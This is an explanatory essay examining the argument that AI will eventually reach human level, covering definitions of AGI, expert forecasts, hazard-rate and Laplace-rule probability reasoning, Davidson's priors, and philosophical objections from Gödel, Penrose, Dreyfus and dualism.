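# The argument that AI will eventually reach human level on any reasonable definition

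## What the claim says

The claim is that people will eventually build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human ability on any reasonable definition of human level. Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson both accept it. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) that by 2029 computers would match people in the areas where people were still ahead. Hanson, an economist who spent nine years in AI research, gives a median date of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and offers to bet that it won't happen in the next thirty years.

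The long-run claim has no date, unlike the claims of Kurzweil and Hanson, who each name a year. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds a very simple version of it. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He was much vaguer about timing when an interviewer in India asked him that February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), LeCun said that it might come in the lifetime of some of the audience but "possibly not in mine". He later said that the field was still very far off, then corrected himself and said it was getting close.

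If Ray Kurzweil's memory is right, many AI experts have agreed since at least 2000 that machines will reach human level, while disagreeing about when. In remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes a conference that Stanford held that year in response to his prediction that this would happen by 2029. Several hundred AI experts came, and by his account about 80 per cent of them agreed that it would happen but expected it to take a hundred years. The figure deserves some caution because it is one man's recollection of a meeting about his own forecast.

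Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad, human-like competence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so too. That same summer, the computer scientist Peter Denning argued in a new book, *Turing's Mistake*, that large parts of human intelligence will always be beyond the reach of machine learning.

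### Possible, feasible, built

People often conflate three claims: that the laws of physics allow human-level AI, that people could build it with means they could obtain, and that someone will build it. "Feasible" refers to the second. Each claim is stronger than the one before, since something can be physically possible but not feasible, or feasible but never built.

AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives the example of Niagara Falls. Over the last ten minutes, the water there has passed through an exact sequence of arrangements. That sequence is physically possible, because it just happened, but it may never be possible to repeat it on purpose. Nobody can turn the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a list of where all the water was. Such a list would not help much anyway, because small errors in placing the water grow until the copy looks nothing like the original.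 AI Impacts also gives an example where the only obstacle is turning the description into specifics. A hash function scrambles data into a short string, and somebody who has the string may know that some input produces it but have no practical way to find that input.

Engineers could build a full-size working copy of the Falls, with a concrete lip and pumps, if it did not have to reproduce the path of each drop. Lifting that much water some fifty metres would take between one and two gigawatts, which a large power station can supply. No such copy exists, because nobody has a reason to pay for one, and it may well never be built.

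Real cases are harder to classify. The Hyperloop was meant to carry passengers between cities in pods, through a tube with most of the air pumped out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who keeps a public scorecard of technology predictions, reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every company that set out to commercialise it has now shut down. In another post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he writes that it "never made technical sense". On that view the Hyperloop was not feasible, at least as a working transport service. An enthusiast could reply that the money and patience ran out first. Someone who knows only that no Hyperloop exists can't tell which of them is right, and the same is true of human-level AI in any year before it exists.

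### The argument in four steps

The usual case for the long-run claim moves through those statements in order:

1. Physical systems already do what human minds do.
2. People can find a way to build a machine that does it.
3. If they can, someone eventually will.
4. So human-level AI will exist.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 gives a reason to believe premise 2. Brains are physical and have human-level intelligence, so no law of nature prevents a physical thing from having it. The Niagara example shows why this reason falls short of a proof.

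AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a longer version in ten steps. It argues for a stronger conclusion, that people will create AI that matches humans at virtually all tasks and substantially beats them at some. To show that this is feasible as well as possible, AI Impacts argues that the two obstacles at Niagara do not seem to apply. It does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a great many arrangements would work, as with the concrete waterfall, so nobody needs to reproduce one particular brain molecule by molecule. AI Impacts also points out that AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level of quality. It would be a little surprising if matching people at those tasks required methods so different that nobody could find them.

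AI Impacts argues that if human-level AI is feasible, people will probably have a financial incentive to build it. Machines that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth something on the scale of the global labour market. Software companies usually keep a good share of what their products are worth, so the creators of such machines probably would too, and so have a reason to build them. AI Impacts calls the step from feasibility to creation "relatively uncertain", because social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive. It therefore concludes only that creation "seems likely".

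Nobody can build human-level AI unless it is feasible, so the probability that someone builds it equals the probability that it is ever feasible multiplied by the probability that someone builds it if it is feasible. For illustration, a person who puts the first probability at 95 per cent and the second at 90 per cent should give the conclusion about 86 per cent. Someone can therefore find each premise very probable without being justified in calling the conclusion certain.

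Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Someone who thinks human thought depends on an immaterial soul, for example, denies premise 1. The conclusion could still be true, because a machine might match human performance in some other way. To reject the conclusion too, the opponent also has to claim that the soul gives people abilities that nothing else could provide.

Denning disputes premise 2. Sandle (2026), reviewing the book in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, takes its central question to be which parts of human intelligence "should not be mistaken for computation". The answer, as InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026) summarises it, is tacit knowledge, meaning the common sense, practical skill, feeling and culture that people cannot put into words or symbols. A great violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil what playing well feels like.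 This argument doesn't require an immaterial mind, since the violinist's skill can sit in nerves and muscle and still resist being written down. Denning also cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down the facts of common sense one at a time, which reached 25 million entries after forty years without producing an intelligent system. Cyc is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tested whether people can type common sense in by hand, and most current systems learn from data instead. Denning replies that language models learn only statistical links between words, not what the words mean.

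Hanson starts from a similar observation, that minds are far more complex than they feel to their owners, but he concludes that human-level AI will arrive late, while Denning concludes that it never will. These conclusions are easy to confuse. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, argues that AI covers only a thin slice of what people call intelligence, and that AGI therefore isn't happening "any time soon, if ever". "Any time soon" is about timing, so only "if ever" bears on the long-run claim.

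Opponents of premise 3 accept that people could build human-level AI but expect a ban, a catastrophe or a lack of interest to prevent it.

One can also object to the wording of the conclusion. Hanna and Bender (2025) complain in *The Myth of AGI* that technology executives talk about AGI as if it were inevitable, when the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology. If they are right, "human-level AI will exist" is too indefinite to be true or false until someone says what would count as human-level, and whether AI must meet just one reasonable definition or all of them.

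### "Human-level" and "AGI"

Human-level AI is AI that matches human ability, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans, which abilities, or how to measure them. AI Impacts sets the standard at the performance of the most proficient human on virtually every task. No single human brain meets that standard, since nobody is at once a leading surgeon, translator and plumber, so the comparison has to be with the whole population of human brains. Hanson was answering a question about a machine that matches or exceeds *most* humans in every intellectual domain. A machine slightly better than the typical person at everything would meet that definition but not the one AI Impacts uses.

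The term "AGI" began as a reaction to the narrowness of most twentieth-century AI systems, which did one job, such as playing chess, and could carry nothing over to another. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* contrasts AGI with this narrow AI and defines it as competence that transfers across tasks and domains. The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. An answer on Stack Exchange quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

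Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* traces the idea behind the name to psychology, where "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, is a single ability thought to underlie performance on many mental tests.

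The term "artificial general intelligence" still has no agreed definition. LeCun thinks people use it to mean human-level AI, and that "general" is the wrong word because evolution gave humans a specialised set of abilities. Humans are weak at some tasks outside that set, such as chess, where a thirty-dollar gadget can beat almost anyone.

### What the claim leaves out

The long-run claim contains no date, so a person can dismiss every forecast in the newspapers and still accept it. Brooks, for example, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans were well over a hundred years away, perhaps many hundreds. In July 2026 he still listed a robot that understands people the way a six-year-old does as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, expects to wait decades for a system that can perform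 any intellectual task a human can, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. These remarks don't show that either man rejects the long-run claim.

The claim also doesn't specify how AI will reach human level. Much of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun doubts that they will lead to human-level AI. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but he argues that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and that the physical world is more like video. He wants systems that learn an abstract description of a scene, leave out unpredictable details, and make predictions within that description. He expects the field to need several such conceptual breakthroughs.

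Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is far more optimistic. The Decoder reports that in 2026 he thought AGI was possible within five years. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, describes a similar dispute among leading figures in January 2026. A few years earlier, Hanson thought brain emulation was slightly more likely to reach human level first. Brain emulation simulates a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. LeCun and Hanson would have little reason to change their long-run views if language models stalled.

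The claim also implies nothing about speed. LeCun insists that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" and that progress will be continuous. Brooks says that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than fifty years of large-scale deployment to do so. Hanson expects rapid growth once human-level AI costs no more to hire than a person. Factories could then make everything needed to build more factories, including the workers, and an economy that now doubles about every fifteen years might double every few months.

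Many supporters also expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that is a further claim. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and sees no reason why machines should stop there. Still, AI could reach human level without going far beyond it. Generality and level of skill are also separate, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Computers already far outdo people at arithmetic and recall, so a machine that matched people at everything else would surpass them overall from the start, though it would still fall well short of being far better than people at everything.

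The claim doesn't address whether human-level AI would be good. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and become healthier and smarter as a result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in the same 2017 collection found human-level AI credible within a few decades, worried that nobody would know how to keep a system doing what its makers intended as its intelligence grew. Hanson thinks humans would get rich very fast, but he also thinks the change would be as big as the shift from foraging to farming, so anyone without qualms about it isn't really paying attention.

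## Why "eventually" asserts less than a date

Anyone who predicts human-level AI by 2035 also predicts it by 2100 and eventually, but someone who predicts it eventually need not accept any particular date. If human-level AI arrives in 2300, the long-run claim is true even though nearly every published date is wrong. A later deadline covers every future that an earlier one covers, so arrival by the later date is at least as probable. For the same reason, arrival at any time is at least as probable as arrival by a given date. It would be inconsistent to give 60 per cent to arrival by 2040 and only 50 per cent to arrival ever.

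"Eventually" asserts less than a date only if "human-level" means the same thing in both claims. An executive who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 has not predicted that it will ever match the best human at every task.

The ranking only compares the claims, so the long-run claim could be more probable than every dated claim and still be improbable. How probable it is depends on what happens to the chances of reaching human level over a very long time.

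### Adding up the yearly chances

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard rate for human-level AI is 2 per cent every year, for ever. The chance of getting through one year without human-level AI is then 0.98, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36. So the chance of arrival is 64 per cent within 50 years, 87 per cent within 100 and 99 per cent within about 228, and it approaches 100 per cent as the period gets longer.

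Any constant rate above zero implies eventual arrival. Someone who gives human-level AI a one in a thousand chance of arriving in the next seven years, and expects that rate to hold, is still committed to its eventual arrival, even though the chance that it has arrived would take about 4,850 years to reach 50%.

This does not prove the long-run claim, because the certainty comes entirely from the assumption that the hazard never fades. The hazard might instead start at 2 per cent and shrink by a twentieth each year, for example if researchers tried their most promising ideas first and money slowly left the field. The yearly hazards would then add up to only 0.4 (0.02/0.05), and the chance that human-level AI never arrives would be about 67 per cent. The two cases would be very hard to tell apart during the first decade, since the chance of arrival by then is 18 per cent with the constant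 hazard and 15 per cent with the fading one.

Arrival is certain only if the yearly hazards sum to infinity, unless some single year has a hazard of 100 per cent. If a year's hazard is h, the chance of getting through that year without arrival is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h). Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of still waiting, which is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. This chance falls to zero if the sum grows without limit, but if the sum is finite, some chance remains that arrival never happens.

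The yearly chances of reaching human level can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, for example, slowly passes any number. So a supporter of the long-run claim doesn't have to believe that progress will continue at today's pace, only that the yearly chance won't shrink too quickly. Human extinction, or anything else that ended research for good, would end the series.

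A cautious supporter may also allow for the possibility that human-level AI can't exist. If they give that a 5 per cent probability and otherwise assume the constant 2 per cent hazard, their probability for the long-run claim starts at 95 per cent and falls with each year of failure. Fifty years of failure are certain if human-level AI is impossible and have a 36 per cent chance if it is possible, so by Bayes's rule the probability of impossibility rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36), or about 13 per cent. It reaches 28 per cent after 100 years and 75 per cent after 200.

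### Seventy years without success

The 2 per cent was only an example. One way to estimate a hazard rate from a record of failure alone is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for calculating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after N sunrises and no failures is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

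For AI, the record usually starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the beginning of the field. That makes 70 years of failure by 2026, on a definition demanding enough that no existing system meets it. The rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year. The chance of a further m years without success is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 and so on, which simplifies to 71/(71 + m). This gives an even chance of success within the next 71 years, but also a one in ten chance of waiting more than 639 years, and the average wait is infinite. Yet the chance of never succeeding is zero, because the chances of success in each year, given failure until then, are 1/72, 1/73, 1/74 and so on, and these sum to infinity.

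Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried the rule on AGI and then rejected it. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Using the rule, the people at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of work and a 91 per cent chance within ten, and hardly any ambitious research project deserves such odds at the start. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83 per cent if one counts in two-year steps and rising to 99 per cent if one counts in months. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a correction for using the rule on events spread over time.

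Davidson's refinement keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster set four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, which Laplace's rule fixes at a half. The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting trials and what counts as one trial. Davidson calls the resulting forecast a "semi-informative prior" because the inputs come from common sense and rough comparisons with other technologies, not from anything more specific about AI.

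One of those comparisons was a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had tried to build, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, though he called all his arguments for these numbers "fairly weak". Starting from 1/300 instead of a half makes a large difference. With one virtual success, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, and it would take another 369 years for the overall chance of success to reach a half.

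The following table compares the chance of arrival within various periods from now. The first three rows start from a hazard of 2 per cent, and the last two start from 70 years of failure.

| Assumption | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% hazard | 18% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| The same, with a 5% chance that it is impossible | 17% | 60% | 82% | 95% |
| 2% hazard that fades by a twentieth each year | 15% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
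| Laplace's rule | 12% | 41% | 58% | 100% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 3% | 12% | 21% | 100% |

The last row has the lowest chance of arrival throughout the next century and still ends in certainty. So a forecaster can be the most sceptical in a group about human-level AI arriving in the next hundred years while being among the most confident that it will arrive eventually.

Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent when he counted research labour, and to 15 per cent when he counted the computing power behind the largest AI systems, because both were growing fast. Combining the approaches, and giving an initial weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

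The choice of trial also affects the long-run claim. Calendar years never run out, so a forecaster who counts them as trials needs no further assumption to conclude that human-level AI will eventually arrive. In Davidson's computing version, one trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing power used so far. If that amount ever stopped growing, the trials would run out, the hazards would have a finite sum, and there would still be some chance that human-level AI never arrives.

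All these priors leave out how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which Davidson concedes is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now looks more likely to make them too low. His framework, which counts the years that have passed without AGI, gives only a 4.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 when updated on its absence through 2025. Yet Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. Forecasts had moved earlier across several methods, including surveys of researchers.

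Seventy years of failure are also weak evidence that AGI is impossible, except for people who had expected success quickly. Davidson tested this by starting with a 20 per cent weight on impossibility. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, failure up to 2020 raised that weight only to 23 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rose to 67 per cent, which Davidson took as a reason to distrust such a high first-trial probability. Under Laplace's rule the weight rises even more, from 5 per cent in 1956 to 79 per cent by 2026.

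### Whether waiting could refute it

A common complaint about "eventually" is that no possible observation could count against it, because in any year a believer can answer "not yet". Critics conclude that the claim is empty.

The critic is right that no finite wait would strictly refute the claim that AI will eventually reach human level. The same is true of the claim that a particular uranium atom will eventually decay, but nobody considers that claim empty, because physicists have a good theory of decay and can check it on many other atoms. The comparison is limited because there is only one human history and no set of other civilisations to check. Support for the long-run claim therefore has to come from the argument's premises, that human-level AI is feasible and that someone would build it if it were. Evidence can bear directly on those premises. A sound proof that no machine could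 do some human task would count heavily against the claim, and so would a long stall despite generous funding.

Each year without human-level AI is also evidence against the claim that AI will eventually reach it, but no amount of waiting can refute the claim, as the rise from 5 to 75 per cent over two centuries shows. The opposite claim, that AI will never reach human level, could turn out false next year, but waiting could never establish that it is true.

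A generous deadline also makes the claim easier to test. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long, absent defeaters", and suggests reading "before long" as "within centuries". Defeaters, such as disasters, unwillingness or active prevention, stop people from using their present or potential ability to build AI. Chalmers doesn't count everything that prevents AI as a defeater, because his claim would then amount to "AI will come unless something stops it", which is nearly trivial. His claim would therefore be wrong if people had still failed by the year 2600 after centuries of peaceful, well-funded effort. He admits that some cases are unclear. A shortage of resources, for example, might count as a defeater, or it might mean that people never had the ability.

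The complaint is fair when people move the date after every failed prediction and stay just as confident in the outcome. Someone in 1965 might have given 90 per cent to human-level AI arriving by 2000, 5 per cent to it arriving later and 5 per cent to it never arriving. When 2000 passed without it, the two remaining possibilities were equally likely, so that person's confidence in eventual arrival should have fallen from 95 per cent to 50. They could avoid this drop by admitting that they had no good grounds for the 90 per cent, but they couldn't reasonably just change the date to 2030.

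### The dates people gave

Chalmers collected several predictions in his 2010 paper. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, by 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones, would come in 2021. Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that human-level AI would come by 2030.

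Good and Yudkowsky were wrong. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky no longer endorsed his estimate of 2021, and the web page containing it was labeled "obsolete". Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions still had about four years to run in December 2026. Three of the four were predicting something beyond the human level, so a miss doesn't by itself show that human-level AI was late, although by most definitions it had not arrived by 2000 either.

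Chalmers disagreed with the reasoning behind some of these dates. Yudkowsky had extrapolated the growth of computer hardware, but Chalmers believed that the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil had relied on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, which Chalmers believed most neuroscientists found too optimistic. Chalmers said he would be "surprised" by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. The central forecasts that Sarma and colleagues report fall before about 2040.

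Predicted dates can be too early or too late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls how bold it used to be to suggest that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. An 8,500-word essay from 2016 defended a greater than 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036. People with "long timelines" at the time saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced within, say, thirty years. Toner complains about how short a "long" timeline has since become. A commenter on her post added that this is true mainly in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes", which is still a claim about timing.

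Recent predictions are often harder to score because of how people word them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025), which would not be proved wrong if 2026 ended without AGI. His later prediction is more useful because it has a deadline. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, so by January 2028, though people will still argue over what counts as that level. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters of AGI have no resolved forecasts against which to check their calibration. Weather forecasters can count how many of the days they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain were wet, but the arrival of AGI is a single event, and people dispute even whether it has happened.

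### People who reject the near date and accept the eventual one

LeCun's remarks on when AI will reach human level have varied considerably, but he has consistently expected it to happen. In 2017 he thought researchers were decades away (Castellanos, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, 2017). In an interview for Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he said of human-level intelligence that "it will happen at some point". If his theories worked and no big obstacles turned up, he expected to know in six or seven years whether the field was on a good path to animal-level intelligence. With some luck, human level would follow "within the decade". In February 2026 he told an audience that human-level intelligence might not come in his lifetime.

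He firmly rejects large language models as the route to human-level AI. Brown University (2026) reports that in April he said hundreds of billions of dollars of investment rested on the assumption that these models will reach human level, and called that assumption "complete BS". At Davos in January he had complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled" and that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench", according to Fortune (2026). His main objection was that current systems can't build a "world model", an internal picture used to predict what will happen next and connect causes with effects. He has a commercial stake in being right, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build systems that can.

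LeCun hasn't softened his position since. In late November 2026 he was arguing that training on written text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). That "never" applies to one way of building AI, not to the long-run claim that AI will reach human level. In the conversation with Manyika, he also dismissed the idea that ten people working in secret could produce AGI within a few years, because a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community.

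In Seoul that October, he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is large, but he still expects the rest to follow gradually. He also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That view is about danger and doesn't change his long-run view.

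Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, writes in his newsletter that anyone who expects the current paradigm to be close to AGI is "delusional". Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) summarises his view that these models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could. "Could" is weaker than LeCun's "no question", so Marcus supports the long-run claim less firmly than LeCun does. Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of those who think AGI needs a new approach.

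A critic interviewed in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, shows the same mixture of impatience and confidence. The critic complains that investors will fund only language models, and is sure that somebody will find a better approach "at some point", but can't tell whether that will take a day or more than ten years. A better approach would still be some way short of human-level AI, which could take much longer.

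### Defending a date with the wrong argument

Predictions that human-level AI will arrive by a near date and that it will arrive eventually are about the same event, so it is easy to defend the first with arguments that support only the second. For example, someone asked why it should arrive by 2030 might answer that brains are physical, that nothing in physics forbids a machine from doing the same work, and that whoever builds one will get rich. All of that may be true, but it would have been equally true in 1965, when Good was predicting 2000.

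The probability that human-level AI arrives by 2030 is the probability that it ever arrives multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it arrives by 2030. Suppose somebody puts these at 80 per cent and 5 per cent, which gives 4 per cent for 2030. A strong argument that human-level AI is feasible, but that has no bearing on when it will arrive, might raise the 80 per cent to 95, which would raise the probability for 2030 to 4.75 per cent. Even a proof of eventual arrival could raise it only to 5 per cent.

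To revise the 5 per cent, a person needs evidence such as how fast systems are improving, what they still can't do, and how long similar gaps took to close. People can reasonably disagree about that evidence, and the disagreement has consequences. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. A good argument that the technology will exist by 2300 is little help to an investor who needs the money back within ten years. Toner makes a similar point about safety. The "short timelines" camp she describes argued that AI might become extremely advanced within ten or twenty years, so preparation should start immediately, while their opponents replied that it wouldn't and that the effort would be wasted. Both sides could have accepted that AI will eventually reach human level and still disagreed about whether to start preparing.

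Opponents can make the same mistake in reverse. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, forecasts that depend on them are doubtful, but it doesn't follow that human-level AI will never come. An opponent would also have to show that every other approach fails, including the ones nobody has thought of yet.

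## The human brain as evidence that it can be done

One approach to human-level AI needs no new idea about how intelligence works, because it copies something that already has it. Chalmers starts from the possibility of brain emulation, and his argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

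He concludes that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist before long, unless something prevents it. He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways, such as a heart or a kidney. The claim that AI will eventually reach human level has no deadline, so it needs only a weaker second premise, that people will be able to emulate a brain at some point.

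### Whether the brain is a machine

Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, and biologists have found no sign that the brain is an exception. The best-known argument that the brain is an exception is mathematical. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that people are more than machines.

The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers, usually called G, which amounts to the claim that the system can't prove G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that G is provable in the system, which contradicts G, and the system would be inconsistent.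 So a consistent system can't prove G, which means that G is true.

Suppose somebody builds a machine to match a mathematician's mind. Everything the machine can prove belongs to some formal system, and that system has its own G, which the machine can't prove. Lucas held that the mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. He held that the same argument works against any other machine.

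Critics dispute the step at which the mathematician sees that G is true. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing this about ordinary arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a human brain could come to accept about numbers would be so complicated that nobody could inspect it and be sure it contained no contradiction. People contradict themselves often enough that it might well contain one. A mathematician who really was such a machine would therefore be in the machine's position, able to prove only the conditional statement.

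Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, defended a more elaborate version of the argument in 1994. He accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, but he thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers believes that these arguments fail, but his reply doesn't depend on that, because his own argument doesn't require AI to be a computer of any kind. If the brain relies on a nonalgorithmic quantum process, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same process.

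The reply preserves the long-run claim. But if Penrose were right, human-level AI could not run on ordinary computers, and nearly everything people have learned about building AI would be of little use. Engineers would have to start again with a process that nobody has identified.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. Ordinary computers can compute only what a Turing machine can (a simple idealised computer with unlimited memory), and he argued that they can never create a system that computes more. Chalmers replied that the theory of computation limits only what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. A computer that could also observe and manipulate noncomputational processes in nature might direct the assembly of a machine that used them, much as a person with no wings can build an aeroplane.

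Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked AI in 1972 by arguing that human skill doesn't consist in following rules about symbols, which was how most AI programs of the time worked. A good driver, for example, doesn't consult a list of rules before braking. As Chalmers notes, the brain could still be a machine even if Dreyfus is right, because a mechanism can work below the level of symbols. Networks of simple connected units are an example. Most of today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks that learned their skills without their makers writing down the rules, so Dreyfus's strongest points apply much less to them than to the programs he criticised.

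That leaves dualism, the view that some aspects of the mind are not physical. Dualism threatens the first premise only in a strong form, in which the nonphysical part affects what people do in a way that nobody could emulate or create artificially. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the strong form. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he says, there isn't much reason to think that its role couldn't be emulated. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, given how little anyone knows about the brain and consciousness. That seems right, and it is a reason to be somewhat less than certain of the first premise.

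### Deutsch's argument from physics

Chalmers supports the second premise partly by claiming that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch published the best-known version of this idea in 1985.

Deutsch began from the Church-Turing thesis, a claim from the 1930s that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following definite rules. He turned it into a claim about the physical world, that one universal computer, given the right program, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A Turing machine doesn't strictly qualify as that computer, because it works in separate steps while classical physics is continuous. Deutsch described a quantum computer that does qualify, and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle.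 An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer to any accuracy, though possibly too slowly to be practical.

In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch applied this to AI. A brain is a finite physical object, so some program, running on a universal computer with enough time and memory, would do everything the brain does, including thinking. Anyone who denies that such a program could exist has to claim that some process in the brain follows laws no computer can simulate.

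Penrose claims that the brain depends on a noncomputable physical process. He expects to find this process where quantum mechanics meets gravity, and physicists have no complete theory that combines the two. The principle fits quantum theory, but it is still a conjecture about the laws of nature, so it can't settle the dispute with him. It does show that his claim requires both new physics and a brain that depends on it.

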